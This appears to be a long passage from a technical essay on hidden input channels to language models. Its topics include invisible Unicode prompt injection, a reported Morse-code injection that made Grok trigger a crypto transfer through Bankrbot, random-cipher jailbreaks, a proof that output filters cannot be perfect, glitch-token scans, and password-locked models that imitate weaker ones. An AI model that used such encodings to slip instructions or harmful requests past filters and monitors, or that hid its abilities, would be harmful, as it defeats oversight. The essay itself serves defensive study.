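In further tests, a visible instruction sometimes overrode the hidden one. When the model was told to ignore any instructions inside the pasted text, the code word appeared in at most one trial per model for each wording. Telling it only to leave out reminders and extra lines worked every time on Gemini 3.6 Flash, but failed in all six trials on Gemini 3.1 Pro and in five of six on Grok 4.5. The reasoning displayed in Grok's chat interface described the conflict between the two instructions and then gave priority to the invisible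 one.

### Removing invisible characters before the model

A developer can close the tag channel with a short program that deletes every code point in the block before the text reaches the model. This works however capable the model is. It has little downside, but it damages the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain tag characters. Those three flags also set off an early version of Microsoft's detector for hidden instructions in email. A more careful filter could keep the tags in a complete flag and delete all others.

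AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns that a single pass of this filter can fail in Java, which stores each tag character as two halves. Deleting a tag that sits between two stray halves can join them into a new tag. The filter therefore has to repeat until it finds nothing more to delete, and should also remove stray halves.

Finding tags doesn't prove that someone is attacking a model. On 9 February 2026 Microsoft's improved detector recorded a sharp rise in hits from finance-themed phishing emails that used tags to get past ordinary filters. That month Rehberger scanned two public collections of skills and found that the invisible characters were mostly parts of emoji, with a few in test cases for security scanners.

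Zero-width characters are much harder to remove because people need them. Graves mentions the damage to Indic scripts and emoji in a single sentence, but it would affect a lot of ordinary writing:

| Character | An ordinary use | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width joiner (U+200D) | Joins a woman and a laptop into one emoji of a woman at a computer | Two separate emoji appear |
| Zero-width joiner (U+200D) | Combines letters in Sinhala, including in the "Sri" of Sri Lanka | The letters appear separately, which is a misspelling |
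| Zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) | Keeps a Persian prefix visually apart from its verb without a space | The two parts run together |
| Zero-width space (U+200B) | Marks where a line may break in Khmer, which puts no spaces between words | Lines may break in the wrong place |

Graves's zero-width encoding uses the last two of these characters. Deleting both would close the channel, but Persian and Khmer writers need them. The paper instead recommends a filter that detects the patterns of particular encodings. In normal text these characters usually appear one at a time between letters, whereas Graves's scheme uses a run of eight for each hidden letter.

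Listing every encoding that uses invisible characters is impractical, because any two such characters can carry any text, as Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* shows. *Sneaky Bits* also describes a scheme that uses variation selectors, 256 characters that normally choose between versions of a symbol. The characters are easier to list than the encodings. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tests all 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories and finds 130 that are invisible in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. This count excludes the variation selectors, which belong to a different category, and the paper warns that a character may be invisible in one program and visible in another. Those 130 characters alone form 8,385 pairs, so an inventory could sensibly list the characters that reach the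 model, and the tester could try a few of the pairs.

### The transfer from Grok's wallet

X strips tag characters from posts, so an attacker there needs another code. In May 2026 somebody reportedly used Morse code, which consists of ordinary dots and dashes.

The case involved two automated accounts on X. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people who tag it in public posts. Bankrbot, run by Bankr, carries out cryptocurrency transactions that users request in ordinary language. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so Grok had one. Whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, according to a Bankr statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

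On 4 May Bankrbot reported sending 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token, from Grok's wallet to a stranger's. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives the fullest account. In that account, the attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok replied with a plain-English translation that included Bankrbot's tag and a request to send the tokens. Bankrbot treated the reply as an instruction from the wallet's owner.

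Some parts of this story are much better established than others:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The wallet sent 3 billion DRB to another address | The public blockchain record, and Bankr's confirmation |
| A prompt injection made Grok issue the instruction | Bankr's statement, and a post by Grok itself |
| The message was in Morse code | Posts on X and later press reports; the original post is gone |
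| A membership token widened the wallet's permissions | Press reports, which disagree about how the token got there |
| 80% of the funds came back | Bankr's developer |

CryptoSlate's reporters could not see the attacker's post because it had already disappeared. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* says nobody ever recovered the exact text. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* accordingly qualifies the Morse code account with "reportedly". OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* presents the account as fact, but that entry is an AI-generated summary. Grok's own post is weak evidence because a chatbot can repeat what other people have posted.

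The value of the tokens is also approximate, with estimates from about $150,000 to $200,000. Two of the reports put it near $174,000 at the time of the transfer.

The membership token came from Bankr's paid club and reportedly gave the wallet wider powers to transfer funds. BeInCrypto and John report that the attacker sent it to Grok's wallet as a gift. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found it already there, and describes it as only one part of the wallet's permissions. If the token was a gift from the attacker, a stranger could expand the wallet's permissions without the owner's consent, which is a serious flaw even without a chatbot involved.

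The reports agree that most of the money was returned but differ on why. Bankr's developer, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said that 80% was returned and that the rest would be discussed with the token's community. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker would keep some of the money as an informal reward for finding the flaw. A group representing the community called the incident theft and said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after its members had obtained the attacker's personal details.

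### Would an inventory have prevented it?

Listing Morse code in an inventory would probably not have prevented the transfer. The cryptanalysis benchmark had already shown in 2025 that several chatbots read Morse well, and nobody at xAI or Bankr would have been surprised that Grok did too.

If the reports are accurate, Grok only had to translate the hidden message and post the result, without obeying it, for Bankrbot to make the transfer. A low compliance rate for Morse in an inventory could therefore have been misleading. It is also unclear whether the attacker needed a code, because none of the reports describes anyone testing whether Grok would repeat the same request in plain English.

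An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored all replies from Grok, to stop one chatbot from passing instructions to another. This would have blocked instructions in Morse code or any other code. OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) records that the developers had cut Grok off by March 2025, after it issued 17 tokens through the service. A later rewrite of the software omitted the block, according to 0xDeployer, and the company added a stronger one after the theft. It also pointed out optional controls, including a setting that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies on X. CryptoSlate suggests further limits outside the model, such as a list of approved recipients, a spending cap and a person's confirmation before each transfer.

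xAI could still have used an inventory as a list of things to test. Its staff could have posted harmless commands for Bankrbot in each code on the list, asked Grok to translate them, and checked whether Bankrbot would act on Grok's replies.

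## Codes taught inside the prompt

xAI could have tested Grok on Morse code because Morse code is much older than Grok. Nobody can test in advance for a code that a user will invent tomorrow and explain in the prompt. Models can learn such codes by in-context learning, and the best-known demonstration uses a real language.

### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether models could translate it with the help of a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, Kalamang suited the test because it uses the Latin alphabet and has no close relative with many speakers, so a model can't guess much from a similar language. For a human comparison, Tanzer read the grammar for more than ten hours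 and then translated the test sentences over several weeks.

The ChrF scores below are for translation from English into Kalamang. Like ChrF++, ChrF measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The first three scores come from *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025), and the others from the Llama 4 model card on Microsoft Azure's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page.

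| Translator | Material | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the first study (2023) | Parts chosen to fit the prompt | 45.8 |
| Human (Tanzer) | Whole book | 57.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Whole book | 59.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | Half the book | 42.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Whole book | 39.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | Half the book | 54.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Whole book | 50.8 |

Sources disagree about whether Gemini beat the human. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, write that it fell short, which is wrong by this measure. They may have had Google's human ratings in mind. Those ratings have a weakness, which Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*: the non-fluent translator scored both the model's translations and their own. The test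 had only 50 short sentences in each direction, so a difference of two points means little.

For an input channel, translation from Kalamang into English matters most. Llama 4 Maverick scored about 46 and Scout about 36, whether they were given half the book or all of it. Kalamang is also becoming a less reliable test. Its grammar is free to download and the test has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen both in training.

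Aycock and colleagues split the grammar book into its translated examples and its explanations, and gave them separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model. They used ChrF++, which also takes word order into account:

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
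| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more translated sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

Adding the explanations to the examples did not help the model read Kalamang. Explanations alone were better than no material, but they also mention Kalamang words, so the model may have used them partly as a dictionary. Shaw and colleagues also found that translated sentences helped most with Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers but little digital text, and that a grammar alone was not enough. *Speaking of Language* describes another study in which a dictionary and a full grammar gave "almost usable translations" into English from languages including Chuvash and Dogri.

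Newer models can make more use of rules. Petty and colleagues invented pairs of languages with made-up words and gave GPT-5 a grammar that included the vocabulary, but no translated sentences. GPT-5 translated almost perfectly when the grammar was small and the sentences were short. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from a few dozen rules towards several thousand. No model can have seen these languages before, so memorisation cannot explain the results.

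Developers can also train a model's general skill at using reference material in the prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, for translating other languages well with such material provided. Its score for translating English into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6, although the training included no Kalamang. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same languages raised the score only to 28.6 and made the model worse at four other languages outside the training set. Training a model this way could therefore open channels in languages absent from the training.

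### Randomly generated alphabets

A random alphabet replaces each letter with another according to a newly generated table. Huang, Li and Tang of Haize Labs, a company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, taught such codes to five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) reports that the models could learn the codes from the prompt and that stronger models could handle harder ones. When a code was too hard, the model produced jumbled text or an unhelpful reply.

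The models' safeguards were weaker in these codes than in English. On HarmBench, the models gave harmful answers to 59–86% of requests. Eleven existing encodings, including Base64 and Morse code, obtained harmful answers to 15–40% of requests with their results pooled. People checked the answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, so false alarms are less of a problem here than in many such studies. The comparison favors the random codes, because the researchers tried many of them on each request and counted any success. Repeated attempts at least doubled the success rate for every model.

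Huang and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to the attack, but their evidence is mixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest attack success rate on HarmBench, but Claude 3 Opus had a lower rate than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, and GPT-4o had a lower rate than GPT-4o-mini. The results better support the narrower claim that stronger models can learn harder codes. Developers have added defences since 2024, but Rivasseau found that newer models can still learn ciphers from the prompt.

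*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless experiment that offers a way to check whether a model is using the code or just guessing from the rest of the text. The experiment replaced some of the words and word pieces in ordinary test questions. In one version, each replaced word always had the same substitute, so a reader could in principle work out the code. In the other, the substitute changed at random each time, so there was no code to work out. The model received solved examples but no codebook.

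Llama 3.1 8B classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. With 20 examples, it was right 72.3% of the time with the consistent code and 64.7% with random substitutes. With 50 examples, it was right 82.6% and 72.5% of the time. The model couldn't decode the random substitutes, so its score with them measures how well it could do using the words that remained. Its higher score with the consistent code is evidence that it learned something about the code. On a test of what pronouns refer to, using a consistent code instead of random substitutes made almost no difference. The gaps were no larger for a model with 70 billion parameters.

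Researchers can also train a model specifically for this task. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a model trained on more than 250,000 prompts, each with a new random alphabet. The model learned to decode letters in alphabets it had never seen. It could also decode letters missing from the examples, apparently from how common each letter is in English.

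How well a model reads a random alphabet depends on what the prompt provides. *Rashid* disguises ten languages, including French and Hindi, with random alphabets and presents them to GPT-5.1 as newly discovered languages. The model never receives the alphabet and could not work it out. In a sample from five of the languages, its translations into English scored 26 on ChrF with no help and 42 when the prompt included word meanings, examples and grammatical notes. It scored 61 on the same languages without the disguise.

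The score of 42 overstates how useful the translations were. An automated judge that counts errors gave the worst possible score to about 88% of the translations into English across the ten languages. People who knew the languages also judged the translations unusable in practice. An inventory entry for random alphabets therefore has to record whether the model had the full table, a word list or only examples.

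### Counting the possible codes

To count the alphabets that move exactly three letters, first choose the three letters, which can be done in 2,600 ways. There are then two ways to rearrange them so that none stays in its place, which gives 5,200 alphabets. The same method works for other numbers of letters:

| Letters moved | Ways to choose them | Ways to rearrange them | Alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
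| 2 | 325 | 1 | 325 |
| 3 | 2,600 | 2 | 5,200 |
| 4 | 14,950 | 9 | 134,550 |

If any number of letters can be moved, there are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible alphabets, including the ordinary one. A computer testing a billion per second would need almost 13 billion years to try them all. The count of alphabets excludes codes that replace letters with numbers, symbols or whole words.

Combining familiar codes produces long lists too. Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, lists 20 transformations, including Base64, Morse code, leetspeak and reversed text. A user can apply one of them, or two or three different ones in a row:

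20 + (20 × 19) + (20 × 19 × 18) = 20 + 380 + 6,840 = 7,240

Some of these sequences make no sense. For example, a transformation that reorders words has to come before Base64, because Base64 text has no separate words to reorder. Different sequences can also produce the same code. Reversing "goat" and then shifting each letter by three gives "wdrj", and so does shifting first. There are therefore fewer than 7,240 distinct codes, but Huang still counts thousands of valid sequences.

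There are too many codes to list individually, but a model doesn't need a separate ability for each of the 4 × 10²⁶ alphabets. A model that can look up each letter in a table can read any of them if the prompt includes the table, as long as it doesn't make too many mistakes.

### A proof that no output filter can be perfect

Instead of listing codes, a developer might check what the model writes. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, prove that a filter cannot do this perfectly if it doesn't know which codes the user can undo.

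The proof concerns invertible transformations. A transformation g, which turns a string x into g(x), is invertible if a reverse rule, g⁻¹, always recovers x from g(x). ROT13 is invertible because applying it twice restores the original text. Deleting every vowel is not invertible, because "bt" could have been "bat" or "boat".

The proof's two main assumptions are that the model can apply any transformation the user describes, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden when encoded if the recipient can decode it. Glukhov and colleagues call the second assumption the invariance of semantic censorship, where "semantic" means that the rule concerns a text's meaning rather than its characters.

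Now suppose that a filter allows some outputs and forbids others. The argument goes like this:

1. Pick any allowed output, such as "The bus leaves at nine", and any forbidden one.
2. Define a code that swaps these two texts and leaves every other text unchanged. The code is invertible, because swapping them again restores the original.
3. If the user has taught the model this code, the model could turn the forbidden text into "The bus leaves at nine", and the user could turn it back.
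4. The filter doesn't know whether the user has this code, so by the second assumption it must forbid the sentence about the bus.
5. The same argument works for every other allowed output, so the filter must forbid everything. The only alternative is to allow everything.

The proof is correct, but its standard is very demanding, because step 4 forbids any sentence that could possibly hide something. A real filter can instead estimate how likely this is and accept some errors in both directions. The code in the example is also useless in practice, because the user would already need to know the forbidden text to write the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would need a general method, such as encryption, that doesn't require knowing the answer in advance. They also note that models make mistakes when they apply transformations, although a tool for running programs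 can largely prevent these.

Another defense against codes taught in the prompt is a filter that reads the whole conversation. The user has to explain the code to the model, so the filter receives the explanation too. It must be able to follow the explanation as well as the model can, which is the parity Wei and colleagues called for. Some encryption would defeat even this filter, because the user can give the model a key that encrypts messages but can't decrypt them. The developer could still check the model's text before encryption, if the model writes it out first.

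The theorem covers only outputs. For inputs, Glukhov and colleagues rely on Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. A prompt can contain a program, so no filter can correctly predict what every such prompt will lead to. Rice's theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as the paper acknowledges, but real prompts and models have limits. A developer can also run the model and inspect the output before releasing it, though this takes a lot of computation.

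Another solution in the paper is to allow only inputs or outputs from a list approved in advance. This would close every unintended channel, but it would also limit a chatbot to fixed options, like a telephone menu. Neither theorem proves it impossible for a developer to describe what a model reads.

### Listing families of codes

An infinite set can have a short description. "All even numbers" is three words long, and "all letter-for-letter alphabets, with the table in the prompt" covers all 4 × 10²⁶ alphabets. An inventory could list families like these in place of single codes, with a limit on difficulty for each:

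| Family | Help in the prompt | What sets the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random alphabets | The full table | Number of letters moved and length of the message |
| Sequences of known transformations | The steps in order | Number of steps |
| Word codes | Examples or a codebook | Share of words replaced |
| Invented languages | Grammar and dictionary | Number of rules, sentence length and script |

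The tester would draw random codes from each family, send a harmless message in each code, and report the share that the model decodes correctly. If a model correctly decodes 285 of 300 messages, each in a different random alphabet, its decoding rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 97%. The interval depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the family's size, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

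Petty and colleagues provide a good template for such a test. They varied grammar size and sentence length, and reported GPT-5's accuracy at each level with 95% confidence intervals. Because a program generated both languages, it could supply a correct translation for every sentence, so the researchers didn't have to rely on overlap scores, which greatly overstated the models' accuracy. For an inventory, the test would also need to run in the other direction, from the invented language into English.

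A sample supports a claim about the average code in the family, for the kinds of message and amount of help that the tester used. This is enough for a decoding rate but can be misleading for a safeguard rate, because an attacker can try many codes and use any that works. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in 90% of random alphabets. If the results were independent, a user who tried 20 alphabets would have an 88% chance of finding one that worked (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Even a perfect result in the sample can leave many codes that work. If the model refuses in all 300 alphabets tested, its true failure rate is probably below 1%, but 1% of all the alphabets is about 4 × 10²⁴. An inventory should therefore also report how often a request gets through after a fixed number of tries with different codes.

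Random sampling also tends to miss the easy codes. About 98% of all alphabets move at least 23 of the 26 letters, so a sample drawn from the whole family would contain almost none that move only a few. A weak model might fail nearly every test even if it can read the easy alphabets well, so the tester should draw a separate sample for each level of difficulty.

The 25 shift ciphers also belong to this family, but a random sample will almost never include one. Codes that models know from training data therefore need their own entries.

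Results can also vary widely within a family. When Petty and colleagues changed the script of the target language but kept the grammar the same, GPT-5 did worse in Cyrillic than in Latin letters, and worse still in Hebrew. In Hebrew with vowel marks, it got every translation wrong, at every grammar size and sentence length. Changing the word order made almost no difference. A tester who sampled only languages in Latin letters would have missed the effect of script. GPT-5 had to write the script in these tests, so it may be much better at reading Hebrew with vowel marks.

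It is therefore hard to know in advance which features should define a family. A tester can compare a few samples that differ in script, length or type of help, and split the family wherever the rates differ substantially. Finding families that nobody has thought to list still requires a search.

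## Searching for unknown channels automatically

Computer processors also accept inputs that their makers never documented. The number of possible inputs is finite, so a search can in principle cover all of them. In 2017 the security researcher Christopher Domas came close to doing this for x86 processors, the family used in most desktop computers and servers.

### Undocumented processor instructions

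An x86 instruction is between 1 and 15 bytes long. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256¹⁵, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶, 15-byte strings to try. At a billion per second, this would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. *Breaking the x86 ISA* (Domas, 2017) describes a way to skip nearly all of them.

Many bytes in an instruction only carry data, such as a number to add or a memory address. Changing them doesn't produce a different kind of instruction. The search skips most of these variations by watching how long each instruction is:

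1. Run a string of fifteen zero bytes and measure how many of them the processor reads as one instruction.
2. Add one to the last byte of that instruction and run it again.
3. If the length or the type of error changes, carry on from the new last byte.
4. Once a byte has gone through all 256 values, move back one byte and increase that one.

If an instruction ends in a four-byte address, for example, the search tries about 1,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses (256 values for each byte). Overall, it tries about 100 million strings.

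To measure each instruction's length, Domas placed each string of bytes across the edge of a block of executable memory. The test program then moved the string back one byte at a time until the whole instruction was inside the block. This works even for instructions that an ordinary program has no permission to use, because the processor reads them before rejecting them. The processor gives a different error for a string that isn't an instruction.

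The last step was to compare the results with a disassembler, a program that turns machine code into readable instructions and relies on the published documentation. If the processor accepted an instruction that the disassembler didn't recognise, the instruction was probably undocumented. Domas tested nine processors and found several kinds of problem:

| Where | What the search found |
|---|---|
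| Intel, AMD and VIA processors | Undocumented instructions, including some that Intel documented only in December 2016 although a processor from 2012 already ran them |
| Nearly all disassemblers | A misreading of certain jump instructions, which could hide malicious code from an analyst |
| Microsoft's Azure cloud service | A harmless error in how it imitates one instruction |
| An unnamed processor | An instruction that let any ordinary program freeze the machine |
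| An Intel Pentium | A famous bug that also freezes the processor |

The Pentium bug was already well known, so finding it again was a useful check that the method works.

The search is not fully exhaustive, although Domas calls it that. It would miss an instruction that behaves differently for one particular four-byte address, and it leaves out a few instructions that would crash the test program. It also covers the processor in only one state. A year later, *God Mode Unlocked* (Domas, 2018) looked for an instruction that works only after a program has switched on a hidden setting. Any of 2,752 bits might have been the switch, and a full scan takes about a day, so repeating it for every bit would have taken seven and a half years.

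Language models have the same problem with hidden states. In Graves's tests, most of the invisible instructions had no effect until the model had Python and a hint, so a scan that didn't provide both would have found very little. Domas's search also depended on two signals that language models don't give. A processor stops reading at the end of an instruction and reports an error when it doesn't recognise one. A model reads the whole prompt and nearly always replies, whether or not it has understood anything.

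### Scanning every token

A language model's vocabulary of tokens is small enough to search completely. Recent open models have between about 32,000 and 262,000 tokens. For each token, the model stores an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training.

Some tokens rarely appear in training because developers usually build the tokenizer from one sample of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first sample may be almost absent from the second. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a single token in the GPT-2 tokenizer. A model given such a token may be unable to repeat it, or may reply with nonsense.

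Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found a way to pick out these under-trained tokens from the embeddings alone. In most models, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step. The embedding of an unused token therefore drifts towards zero. If each step shrank it by 0.001% (an invented figure), less than 1% of it would remain after 500,000 steps. The indicator is the embedding's length:

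‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²)

Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, and there this indicator doesn't work. Training changes every output embedding at every step, and it pushes all the unused tokens in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo therefore averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference u, and measured how far each token's direction was from it:

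distance = 1 − (e · u) ÷ (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near zero suggests that the model hardly saw the token in training.

They then took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% in every prompt. For the open model OLMo v1.7, they also ran this check on all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191. The 2% shortlist of 993 tokens included 175 of these, or 92%.

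Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. A major cause seems to be a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. GPT-NeoX 20B uses a tokenizer built from its own training text and had only 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo uses nearly the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it had 175 tokens on its shortlist.

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) searches for tokens for which the model's predictions are uncertain. The program prompts the model to repeat a token and calculates the entropy of its prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible answers. It then estimates the entropy for the 32 tokens with the most similar embeddings, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from the one with the highest entropy. Across ten models, the first 1,000 tokens tested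 included 612 faulty ones on average, about 10% more than with the best earlier method.

Two years later, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, simply tested every token in ten models. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. Their counts are far higher than Land and Bartolo's for closely related models:

| Model family | Vocabulary | Confirmed by Land and Bartolo | Model failed to repeat (Tang) | Model failed any of the three tasks (Tang) |
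|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 11,733 | 22,026 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 and v0.2 | 32,000 | 53 | 3,058 | 6,240 |

The models in each row are slightly different versions, but most of the gap must come from the tests. Land and Bartolo checked only their shortlist and counted a token only if the model almost never produced it. Tang and colleagues gave the model one attempt at each task and required an exact answer. Even a complete search can therefore give counts that differ by a factor of 40, depending on the definition of failure. The size of any inventory of channels would likewise depend on its cut-off for decoding.

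### What the vocabulary reveals about channels

Under-trained tokens are mostly the opposite of unintended channels, because they mark places where a model fails to read ordinary text. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model correctly describes "fort awesome" as an icon library, but takes "fortawesome", which contains a faulty token, for a game about building forts. When the researchers replaced such tokens with shorter ones that spell the same text, the models passed all three tasks for 85% of the replaced tokens.

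Tang and colleagues also inserted the faulty tokens into harmful requests. The models gave unsafe answers 23.4% of the time, and the replacement reduced this to 6.1%.

A vocabulary can also give clues to real channels, since a string usually becomes a token only if it occurred often in the tokenizer's sample. Land and Bartolo traced some tokens in StarCoder2, a model for programming, to a document full of Base64 strings, and others to a list of Swiss German dialect words. In Cohere's Command R they found tokens made of pieces of the English flag emoji and its invisible tag characters. These tokens came from a program that converts Wikipedia pages into plain text. Embrace The Red had suggested that models can read tag characters because they appeared in the training data, and the converted pages are a plausible source. But a token doesn't show that a channel exists, because the model may have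 learned nothing about it.

The output embeddings can be misleading for the same reason. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) analysed them with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a table of numbers, and listed the tokens furthest along each direction. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require running the model. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the most tightly clustered group was English words spelled with the long s (ſ), which printers stopped using around 1800. Miyashita concludes that Google trained the model on a large amount of old text.

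Land and Bartolo found many long-s tokens among the under-trained ones in the first generation of Gemma. They argue that under-trained tokens cluster together because training pushes them all the same way. A tight cluster of long-s tokens could therefore mean that the old spellings were common in the tokenizer's sample but rare in the model's training data. Asking Gemma simple questions in eighteenth-century spelling would be a better test than clustering of whether it can read them.

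Testing every token separately also leaves out all the ways to combine them. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 16 billion pairs. Even a single text has many forms, because a ten-letter word can be cut into pieces in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and the tokenizer normally produces just one of them. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) measures how well models cope with the others. These are the scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where guessing would give about 25%:

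| Model | Normal tokens | Random cuts | One character at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 68.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 56.6% | 44.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.5% | 43.2% | 30.4% |

Qwen's score drops by only about seven points when every word is split into single-letter tokens. A person typing into a chatbot can't directly choose how the text is split, but someone who runs an open model can feed it any sequence of tokens. A scan of single tokens would not reveal Qwen's ability to read words split this way.

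### Letting one model test another

Most channels depend on how tokens are combined, and nobody can try every combination. The alternative is to have a program keep proposing new things to try. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, built such a system for abilities in general. One model, which they call the scientist, invents tasks for another, the subject. The two can also be the same model. Each round works like this:

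1. The scientist receives a sample of earlier tasks from an archive, which starts with a few trivial ones.
2. It writes a new type of task as a short Python program with two examples, instructions and a way to score the answers. It can revise the program after seeing how the subject does.
3. GPT-4o compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't "interestingly new".
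4. The subject tries the task five times and passes if it succeeds at least 60% of the time. The system stores the task and the result in the archive.

Scoring is by program where a task has one correct answer, and otherwise GPT-4o acts as judge. Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds for each of three pairs of models:

| Scientist | Subject | New tasks | Groups of similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
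| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

The first run cost about $450, or 34 cents for each new task. It found some very basic failures. For example, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12 when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4.

In the run with GPT-4o in both roles, people judged 92.2% of sampled tasks to be clear and valid. The automated scores agreed fairly well with human ones (F1 score of 0.86), but were slightly too high and less reliable on the hardest tasks. People disagreed more about which results were interesting. Participants called about 37% of the tasks surprising, too many for a useful filter, so the researchers chose the highlights themselves.

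A few ciphers came up even though Lu and colleagues didn't aim the system at input formats. In one, Claude asked GPT-4o to assign each letter of the alphabet to one of ten colors and then encode a sentence. GPT-4o used animals instead, which the researchers list as a failure to follow instructions. Even with colors, nobody could have reliably decoded the message, because some of the 26 letters would have had to share a color.

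A version for finding input channels would need to rule out codes like this. The scientist could write two programs, one to encode messages and one to decode them. A computer would run both on random messages and discard any code that didn't restore them exactly. The subject would then get harmless encoded questions, first without a hint and later with the rule, and a program would check its answers. These checks would remove most of the need for a model as judge.

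A program could also check for novelty by applying each code to the same test messages. Two codes that gave identical results would count as one, however differently the scientist described them. This check wouldn't work for natural languages.

The questions would have to be new as well. One success in the paper's appendix is a "variant" of Einstein's riddle about five houses. Its clues are from the zebra puzzle, which magazines have printed since the 1960s, so GPT-4o may have remembered the answer. In a test of codes, a familiar question could let the model guess the message from a few decoded words, as GPT-4 did with ROT13.

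The biggest limitation is that the search covers only the tasks the scientist proposes. Claude proposed many kinds of task that GPT-4o did not, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists for this reason. Even so, models trained on similar text are likely to miss some of the same channels. A scientist trained before January 2024, when Riley Goodside demonstrated hidden tag text, might never have proposed testing for it.

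### Checking the search against abilities that are known to exist

A search may find nothing because there is nothing to find or because the search is poor. Researchers can tell the difference by testing the search on a model with an ability they have deliberately hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without using the password.

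For example, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write code as badly as Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, unless it received the password. They did the same for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of programming errors. The results depended on what the testers had to work with:

| Training without the password | How much of the ability came back |
|---|---|
| Good example answers, for tasks with long answers | Often most of it after a single example, though explanations of errors stayed well below the level with the password |
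| Good example answers, for multiple-choice questions | Most of it, after a few hundred examples |
| Answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B | More than Llama 7B's own ability, but often far less than the full amount |
| Only a score of right or wrong for the model's own answers | Most of it for code and explanations of errors, much less for mathematics |

The last method, reinforcement learning, only works if the model sometimes gets answers right by chance, because training needs correct answers to reward. In mathematics, the locked model was imitating a model so weak that correct answers were rare. A search for channels could have the same problem with a code that the model almost never tries to decode.

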